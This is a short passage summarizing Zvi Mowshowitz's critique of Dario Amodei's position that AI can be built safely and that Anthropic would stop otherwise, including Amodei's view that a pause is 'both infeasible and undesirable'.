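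Amodei answers that he believes companies can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would notice that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Agreements and inspections could make one feasible, but if he would still find it undesirable, he would not stop for long, however large the lead.
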